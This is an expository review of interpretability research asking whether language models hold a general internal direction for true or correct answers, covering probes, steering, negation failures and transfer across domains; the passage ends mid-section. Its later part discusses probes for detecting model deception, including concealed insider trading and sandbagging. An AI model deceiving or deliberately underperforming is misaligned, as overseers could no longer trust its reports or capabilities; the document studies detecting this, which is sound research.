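# Do language models have a general internal direction for correct or good answers?

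## The question, and how a direction is found and tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Researchers looking for evaluations in them have found patterns that separate true statements from false ones, right answers from wrong ones, and attempts that are going well from attempts that are going badly. Nobody has settled whether these are one pattern that works across subjects, several related patterns, or partly by-products of how people build the tests.

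The question matters in practice because, if a model marks its good answers internally, people could read the mark instead of relying on what the model writes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of a model that interviews job candidates and recommends some of them. Its written reasons may have little to do with the computation behind the recommendation, which could depend on race or gender, and nobody could tell from the text alone.

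Such a mark would be most useful on questions that nobody has answered. But researchers can only build and check a reader for it on questions that people have already settled, where truth coincides with many other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners. A reader that tracks one of these properties will do very well on the test set but may fail on the unanswered questions, where it is needed. Most of the mark's practical value therefore depends on how general it is.

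A model also need not have any internal mark of correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. When a model declines to answer, its own computation produced that decision, so its activations must contain some trace of it. But whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model may not represent the relevant facts accurately. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may have no second record of the right one. A successful probe therefore detects at most something like the model's own estimate of correctness, which will be wrong where the model is misinformed.

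### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

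$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. At layer $\ell$ it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B most closely. This open model has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

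Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", the model predicts the next word from only the last layer's vector over "in", so any information about New Orleans that it uses must have reached that position by then. For the same reason, researchers usually read the vector at a statement's final token, often the full stop, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. The choice of layer also matters, because Poulis and colleagues found that early layers can yield a direction that tracks surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "not", and that researchers could mistake for truth until they test it on other sentences.

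The architecture does not single out the individual axes of the residual stream, so none of the 4,096 numbers has to mean anything by itself. A concept can lie along any direction, meaning any fixed vector $v$ in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts do lie along directions. The dot product $v \cdot h$, called the projection, then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding some of $v$ to the stream should make the model act as if the concept were more strongly present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts work this way, and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, that all do. Some concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, so a failed search for a direction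 does not show that the model lacks the concept.

### Two ways to find a direction

Both standard methods start with activations labelled, for example, "right" or "wrong". A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict such a label. The probes here are linear, so each consists of one direction and a cut-off.

The simpler method takes the average activation of each class and subtracts:

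$$v = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a model's residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. Two right answers give the activations (3, 0) and (5, 2), and two wrong answers give (0, 0) and (2, 2). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and the direction is the difference between them, $v$ = (3, 0). The right answers score 9 and 15 on it, and the wrong ones score 0 and 6. The point halfway between the means scores 7.5, a natural cut-off. A fifth activation, (4, 3), scores 3 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 12, so the probe labels it as a right answer.

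Logistic regression looks instead for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best predict the labels through the formula

$$p(\text{right} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and takes $w$ as the direction. On the same four points $w$ ends up pointing along (1, −1). The right answers both score 3, the wrong ones both score 0, and the cut-off is 1.5. The fifth activation scores 4 − 3 = 1, so this probe labels it wrong.

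The two methods disagree because the toy data contain a second feature. Suppose longer answers move the activation along the diagonal (1, 1), and being right moves it 3 steps along the horizontal axis. Each class then has one short answer and one long one. The fifth activation is 3 steps of length plus 1 step of correctness, so it is closer in correctness to the wrong answers. Logistic regression classifies it correctly because its direction is tilted so that length cancels out. But the tilted direction poorly describes how correctness changes the activation in this model. Adding (3, 0) to the wrong answer at (0, 0) gives a right answer. Adding 1.5 × (1, −1) instead gives (1.5, −1.5), which has the same score of 3 as a right answer but resembles no answer in the data.

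Marks and Tegmark (2023) pointed out this weakness of logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth*. In their experiments on truth, different types of probe classified about equally well, but the difference of means gave the direction with the largest effect on the model's output in seven of eight conditions. Logistic regression and the difference of means can also give nearly the same direction, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* when they fitted both to positive and negative adjectives in a small model.

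### Measuring and intervening

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a direction sorts items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so it doesn't require a cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. Both directions in the toy example reach 1.0 on the four labelled points. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the direction tends to score incorrect items higher than correct ones.

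Cosine similarity compares two directions with each other:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 0) and (1, −1) it is 0.71. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 between two probe directions is weak alignment but far more than chance would produce. Some researchers also weight the comparison by how the activations vary (covariance-weighted similarity), which can change the result.

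Transfer means taking a direction from one domain, applying it unchanged in another, and measuring the AUROC there.

To find out whether a direction does anything, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1:

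$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Information can remain in an activation after the direction a probe found for it is ablated, so ablation alone doesn't show whether the model needs that information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which an activation stores a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the left-hand copy. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe can no longer detect $y$, but a new one can read it from the remaining copy without loss. In the sequence models Jiang tested, new probes recovered the original accuracy every time, so neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one showed whether the model needed the fact. A sounder procedure is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

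A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect which texts activate each direction, and can find ones that nobody had thought to label. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant, typically by rewarding answers that are rated highly by people or by a reward model that predicts people's ratings. Because post-training favours some answers over others, it could create an internal direction for good answers or alter an existing one.

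### Four meanings of "correct" and "good"

A probe learns whatever its labels distinguish, and researchers in this area use at least four kinds of label.

Truth is a property of a statement, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whether the model wrote it or read it. Marks and Tegmark consider only this sense of truth and leave out question-and-answer text such as "What country is Paris in? France". A direction that separates true statements from false ones is called a truth direction.

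An answer is right or wrong only in relation to a question. "France", for example, is neither true nor false by itself. Researchers usually compare the answer, often one the model itself generated, with an answer key. The vector derived from these comparisons is an answer-correctness direction. It may or may not be the same as a truth direction, and Poulis and colleagues treat research on the correctness of a model's outputs as separate from their own work on statements given to a model.

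A third kind of label applies to an attempt that is still under way. In reinforcement learning, "value" means expected future reward. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) adapts the term to language models, defining it as the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goals. "The model expects to succeed" is shorthand for a high reading on a direction for value. The reading can be high while the model is heading towards a wrong result, and low shortly before it finds the right one by luck.

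Last, the content itself can be good, as when an event is welcome, an action is kind, or a task is one the model tends to choose over others. This sense of "good" has no answer key. A report of an earthquake can be true, correct as an answer and confidently given, and still be bad news.

On ordinary quiz questions these labels mostly agree, so a probe can score well without anyone knowing which of them it learned. They can differ when a user asks for a wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark use such a case, in which the instruction is to answer incorrectly and the text then places Paris in Egypt, to separate truth from compliance. An example on a different subject involves all four labels. A user tells a model to answer incorrectly how many people died when the Titanic sank, and the model replies that everyone survived. The statement is false. The answer is wrong if the grader goes by the answer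 key, but right if the grader goes by the instruction. The attempt is going well, and the content would be good news if it were true.

### Four tests for a general direction

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate, coherent (a sentence and its negation should not both be represented as true), and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. The tests for a general direction of correctness or goodness are similar, except that uniformity is split into two tests because the evidence differs a great deal between them.

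Joint fit tests whether one direction can separate right from wrong answers in every domain when researchers may use all the domains to fit it. The direction has to separate them within each domain, not just in the pooled data. Suppose a model gets 90% of history questions and 20% of mathematics questions right, with equally many of each. A direction that detects only whether a question is about history would have an AUROC of about 0.85 on the pooled questions but 0.5 within each subject.

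Even a sound joint fit is fairly weak evidence that a model has a single feature for correctness. If the correctness directions for ten domains were all perpendicular, the domains would share no common direction, but the sum of the ten unit vectors would still have a cosine of about 0.32 with each (1 divided by the square root of 10). That sum would separate right from wrong answers in all ten domains, provided the answers were far enough apart compared with the noise. A space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for ten perpendicular directions. A joint fit can therefore produce one useful direction that works in every domain tested, even if the model has no single feature for correctness.

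Transfer is a harder test to pass, because a direction found in one domain has to work in others that weren't used to find it. Anyone who wants to check answers in a new field faces the same problem. Success is good evidence that the domains share a signal, so long as they don't also share a confound. Failure is harder to interpret. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) attributes failed transfer between question sets to the signals having different directions, not to a missing signal. Each set had a readable correctness signal of its own, and fitting on several sets at once considerably improved transfer in the instruction-tuned models it covers. This pattern has two explanations. The model may have separate signals, which the joint fit averages, as in the example of the ten domains. Or it may have one general signal that a probe fitted on a single domain can miss, because many directions sort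 that domain's answers equally well. Finding that a joint fit works but transfer fails isn't enough alone to tell which explanation is right.

A test of causal use checks whether moving an activation along the direction changes behaviour in the way the interpretation predicts, and the prediction has to be specific. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. Recommending the apple, or producing gibberish, would show only that the push did damage. Pushes of the same size in random directions are a natural comparison.

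A direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for steering, or the reverse. According to *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the vector that best detects a concept can be very different from the one that best steers it, even when both operations are linear, as with (1, −1) and (3, 0) in the toy example. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering can work by disturbing several features at once or through a pathway the model does not normally use. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it does not show how the model produces that behaviour without intervention.

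Specificity requires that the direction track correctness and not something correlated with it. One difficulty is that the probe itself can memorise. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its performance on the real task and on the control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than non-linear ones, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

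A selective probe can still detect the wrong property. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first subtracted activations for a question with no answer from activations for the same question with its correct answer. The resulting direction was very consistent across questions but mostly useless for choosing between answers, because it captured the presence of an answer. When they instead subtracted activations for the question with a wrong answer, the direction did pick out correct answers. Evaluative directions have the same problem. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* notes that a probe for a model's preferences may simply detect that a task is mathematics, if the model prefers mathematics.

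For answers, the most persistent confound is probably question difficulty. Models answer easy questions correctly more often, so a probe that detects easy questions will appear to detect correct answers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 0.05 AUROC over a baseline that includes question features. A correctness probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a baseline that uses only the question, though such small gains do not prove that correctness is missing from the activations. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty entirely.

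It does not remove every confound. The right answer may still be longer, better formatted or given with more confidence, and each of these differences needs its own control. In conversation, agreement with the user is another confound. Users who state a view are often correct, so "matches what the user said" and "is right" will coincide in most of the data, and only cases in which the user is wrong can separate them.

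## Truth of statements: where one direction transfers and where it fails

One of the first searches for a truth direction used no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to read answers from a model's activations when people cannot supply the right answers. False statements in a text make further false statements more likely, so a model should predict text better if it tracks whether the text so far is true. This gave them some reason to expect a readable signal in the activations.

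### Searching without labels

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question goes into the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true, but the method uses no labels to indicate which. The model's activations also differ simply because the texts end in different words. Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No".

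A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two penalties:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. A probe could achieve this by giving every answer 0.5, so the confidence penalty discourages that. The consistency and confidence penalties add up to 0 + 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0 + 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.64 + 0.81 for 0.9 and 0.9. The penalties don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with each end treated as "true" and kept the higher result.

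CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. The models' own outputs, corrected for bias towards one answer, reached 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also took a probe trained on Amazon product reviews, where the two answers are "Positive" and "Negative", and applied it to other datasets. It averaged 71.8%, so the direction did not depend on one topic or one pair of answer words.

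They also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions. In one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Opening with correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it. The result therefore doesn't show that UnifiedQA represented the right answer internally while writing the wrong one.

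The deeper problem is that neither penalty mentions truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both of them perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose a probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

$$p^+ - (1 - p^-) = h - h = 0 \qquad \min(h, 1 - h) = 0$$

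A probe that outputs 1 whenever a question mentions an animal therefore does as well as one that outputs 1 whenever the answer is yes.

The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Two other unsupervised methods failed in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which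 may not be what the model has learned about the world.

### Labelled statements

Labels remove this ambiguity on the training data. Marks and Tegmark collected true and false statements about the locations of cities, translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. The statements were so simple that the Llama 2 models they studied, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, had almost certainly learned the relevant facts.

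They first looked for where a model stores a statement's truth. They had the model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then repeated the run, each time replacing one activation with the matching one from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing activations at the end of the sentence and its full stop moved the output towards TRUE, so information about the whole sentence had collected there. Replacing those at the very end of the prompt, just before the model's verdict, had a similar effect, but these activations encode the verdict itself.

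Probes on the end-of-sentence vectors transferred well in the larger models. Probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, although the two kinds of sentence share almost no words. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model.

A probe could separate true from false statements by detecting probable text, since true statements are usually more probable. The correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text was 0.95 for the Spanish translations and −0.89 for the negated translations. Negation reverses the relation because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate probable from improbable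 text, it did worse than chance on datasets where the relation was reversed. The truth probes must therefore have detected something other than probability.

Next came the test of causal use. Marks and Tegmark showed the model a few translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, and shifted that statement's activations along a truth direction. Let $D$ be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The size of the effect on false statements is

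$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

which is 0 if the shift changes nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and 0.97 for the opposite change. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52.

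These are large effects for a direction that came from sentences about cities. But a direction fitted only to probable and improbable text, with no true or false labels, also scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability nearly coincide on the Spanish translations, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the direction influences the model's verdict than that it represents truth. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate truth from probability much better.

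### Why "not" reverses a probe

Negation had already caused problems for the earlier probes that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The probes are small neural networks, which makes them more flexible than a single direction. After training on statements about animals, cities, companies, elements and inventions, they classified statements about a new topic, scientific facts, with 83% accuracy.

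Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 41%, and to 37% at two slightly earlier layers. These scores are below 50%, so the probes tended to label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. When they added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

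Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature for close association between terms, such as "Beijing" and "China", would produce this reversal. In affirmative sentences, the closely associated pairs are the true ones. Inserting "not" flips the truth value but leaves the association unchanged, so a probe that learned association gets negated sentences backwards.

In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, gave the failure a geometric explanation with two directions. A general direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ also separates them, but the other way round for negated statements. Write $\tau = +1$ for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p = +1$ for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In its simplest form, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

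$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

True and false affirmative statements then differ along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. A difference-of-means probe fitted to affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$, so the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

The probe transfers if the general component is larger than the polarity component, and its accuracy drops to chance if the two are equal. If the polarity component is larger, the scores are inverted, as Levinstein and Herrmann's were. Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity component $t_P$ and leaves the general component $t_G$.

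Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They report that their classifier, trained on simple affirmative and negated statements, also recognised, with 93.8% accuracy, lies that a model itself produced in 52 role-play-like scenarios. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors agreed that $t_G$ could be a combination of several features, and that only tests on many more kinds of text could make anyone confident that it is a single feature.

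Poulis and colleagues measured the two components across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the results fit the formula. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounts for more than $t_P$, whose share is falling. A probe trained on affirmative city statements separates true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative city statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, its AUROC is close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it almost always ranks false statements above true ones, but it begins to work in the middle layers.

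Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture seems to describe an intermediate stage of the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the directions for city statements and their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular and finally align.

Larger and more capable models also handle negation better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations:

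| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, four types of probe gave nearly the same results, so Bao and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to the models rather than the probing technique. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a generous standard. They also probed only one layer per model, and given the findings on layers, some of the failures may have come from probing too early a layer. Their control for artefacts is more convincing, and it shows that the probes did not create the separation by themselves. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about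 animals, against 1.0 on the trained model.

### From single facts to counting and arithmetic

A truth direction that works on simple statements like "Paris is in France" would be more useful if it also worked on harder questions. Bao and colleagues tested their probes on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and trivia questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements mostly did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, 55% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the generated answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. This means about four fifths of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were more than a third of the answers it accepted.

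Exam and trivia questions differ from simple statements in subject, format and difficulty, so it is hard to tell which difference limits the probe. Poulis and colleagues therefore varied the number of steps needed to check a statement while holding the subject fixed. Six of their nine tasks use only the locations of cities, and the other three use arithmetic. False arithmetic answers are off by at most 10, so that they are not obviously wrong.

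| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Both: Paris is in France, and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Double count over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
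| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

They trained a separate probe for each task at every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The figures here are for Llama-3.1-8B. Truth became readable in the early to middle layers for the first four tasks, but much later for arithmetic and longer counts. At layer 12, for example, the probe for one-operation arithmetic had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on its own task. This timing fits other evidence that models compute sums in their middle and late layers. Testing only a layer that works well for facts would therefore make it look as if the model doesn't represent whether arithmetic statements are true.

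The count over two cities behaves like a fact because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting. This shortcut no longer works with three cities, and the probe's performance on its own task drops. Lengthening the list to four or five cities makes little further difference, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

Transfer stops at the same boundary. At layer 25, the single-fact probe works on negated facts, pairs of facts and counts over two cities, but does much worse on counts over more cities. Training on a harder task doesn't remove this limit. A probe trained on counts over two cities has an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, close to chance, while a probe trained on the five-city task reaches 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations stays below 0.65 on three. The limit on transfer to harder city tasks appeared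 in all four models.

This has two possible explanations. The model may represent the truth of hard statements along a different direction, in which case no general truth direction exists. Or it may not have computed whether the statement is true by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case no probe could find a truth signal there. Burns and colleagues had already noted that their method works only if the model can evaluate a statement's truth and actually does so.

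For multi-step arithmetic, the second explanation looks better. True and false equations with two or three operations are thoroughly mixed even along the direction that best separates them. But a probe trained only on one-operation equations, which the model evidently can check, separates true from false statements about cities, including negations and pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. Arithmetic and geography have little in common besides truth, so this is some of the best evidence that models represent truth in a shared way once they have computed it.

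The five-city count is a less clear case. The task's own probe scores 0.82, so the activations contain usable information about the answer, but the transferred probe misses nearly all of it. Poulis and colleagues conclude that inability to do the task cannot explain the failure. But 0.82 is well below the near-perfect scores for simple facts, so the model may represent the count only roughly. The task's own probe could be detecting that rough estimate, or a surface feature correlated with it, rather than a finished judgement.

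A more decisive experiment would keep only the statements that the model judges correctly when asked, and test whether transfer recovers. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether it would. Failed transfer is weak evidence against a general direction, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also argues. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, support a more optimistic view of whether such a direction exists, using probes trained on some forty datasets.

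The variance figures also help explain why early methods succeeded without labels. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variation among activations for single facts and 29% for pairs of facts, but only about 1% for five-city counts and one-operation arithmetic. An unsupervised method that finds the most prominent feature therefore has a fair chance of finding the truth direction on easy statements but a much lower chance on hard ones.

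### Instructions, wording and role-play

So far the models had only read the statements. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each one and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions changed, and for simple facts the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Differently worded instructions gave very similar directions, and replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. But leaving out the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to the originals.

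The vector after "Answer:" plausibly encodes the verdict the model is about to give, like the vectors at the end of Marks and Tegmark's prompts. The model may store a verdict differently from the truth of a sentence it has just read. Unrelated text of the same length also moved the directions, though less.

Asking the model to judge the statements also improved some transfer. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple city statements without this instruction, but their average AUROC rose to 0.96 with it. This suggests that the earlier transfer failed partly because nothing in the prompt required the model to check the statements. The improvement did not extend to long counts, and in the Gemma models it mainly affected probes trained on counting, so which probes improve depends on the model family.

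Truth probes also depend on familiar wording. Poulis and colleagues cite experiments that corrupted the input statements instead of making them harder, and these likewise showed that the probes were more fragile than earlier researchers had assumed. They also cite a 2025 result by Schouten and colleagues, in which placing a premise before a statement could change whether the probe classified the statement as true.

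That is not necessarily a fault, because a reader who accepts a premise should sometimes change their mind about what follows. But it means the probe may be measuring truth given the context rather than truth in the world. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, reports that the truth directions with and without added context are roughly perpendicular in early layers and converge in the middle ones, and that context generally pushes true and false statements further apart.

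Role-play is a harder test, because the context calls for false statements. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had Llama-3.3-70B play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as true if it matched the one the model gives as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions on which that answer is also factually correct. They placed each question's true answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt, so that the label could not be inferred from the prompt alone.

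A probe trained on plain affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words had an AUROC of 0.61 on these answers. Much of the difficulty came from the chat format. Training on the same statements inside a chat, and reading the token that ends the model's turn, raised the AUROC to 0.89.

A second test compared correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. The model was told to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. The plain-statement probe had an AUROC of 0.07 and the chat version 0.11, so both almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. In ordinary data, truthful answers also follow instructions, and the probes' training data had not separated the two.

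Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding yes-or-no questions to the training data, each with an instruction to give the factually wrong answer, and labelling them by the facts. They also added a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements. The resulting linear probe scored 0.98 on the role-play answers and 1.00 on the bracket test. The perfect score is partly to be expected, since the new examples were designed to make truth and obedience conflict. The role-play score is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. At least for facts that the model has firmly learned, one direction can recover the ordinary assistant's answer while the model is playing someone who denies it.

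It is too early to conclude that this direction represents only truth. The probe by Von Klinski and colleagues also passed two further tests, one in which the context made false answers more probable and one in which a character privately believed something false. But so did a different kind of probe by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" In Gemma 4, that probe was nearly perfect on both of these tests and on the bracket test, but its AUROC on the role-play answers was only 0.17.

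## Shared directions found by training on many domains

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed a truth probe by adding new kinds of examples to its training data. Other researchers have done this on a larger scale, pooling data from many domains to look for one direction that works in all of them. This could work because a probe trained on one domain can fail elsewhere even when the model has a general direction.

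Suppose true and false statements in domain A differ by 3 units along a general truth axis and by 3 units along an axis that matters only in A, and the noise on each axis has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A difference-of-means probe trained on A weights the two axes equally and separates true from false statements almost perfectly. In domain B, true and false statements also differ by 3 units along the general axis, but the other axis tracks something unrelated to truth, such as topic, and has a standard deviation of 6 units. The probe's AUROC in B is 0.64, while a probe using only the general axis would reach 0.98. Someone with data only from A could not tell which axis is the general one.

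In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to separate honest from deceptive answers in role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then restricted the probe to about 15 principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832, close to those of probes trained on the target data (0.936 and 0.869).

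The restricted probe's weights came entirely from the role-play data, so those data contained most of the information it needed. But Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labelled target examples, which nobody would have in a new field. When a language model instead chose the components it judged likely to generalise, without target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Failed transfer therefore doesn't rule out a usable shared signal, but finding that signal is much harder without labels from the new domain.

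### Forty-one datasets and three new tasks

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of pooling datasets. They collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 tasks, such as judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and answering questions about a passage. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat each question with a right or wrong answer. They used 41 datasets from 14 tasks for training and the other eight for testing. The three test tasks were short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

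For comparison, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but close to chance on the eight test datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| Probability the model assigns to the answer | 60.9% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
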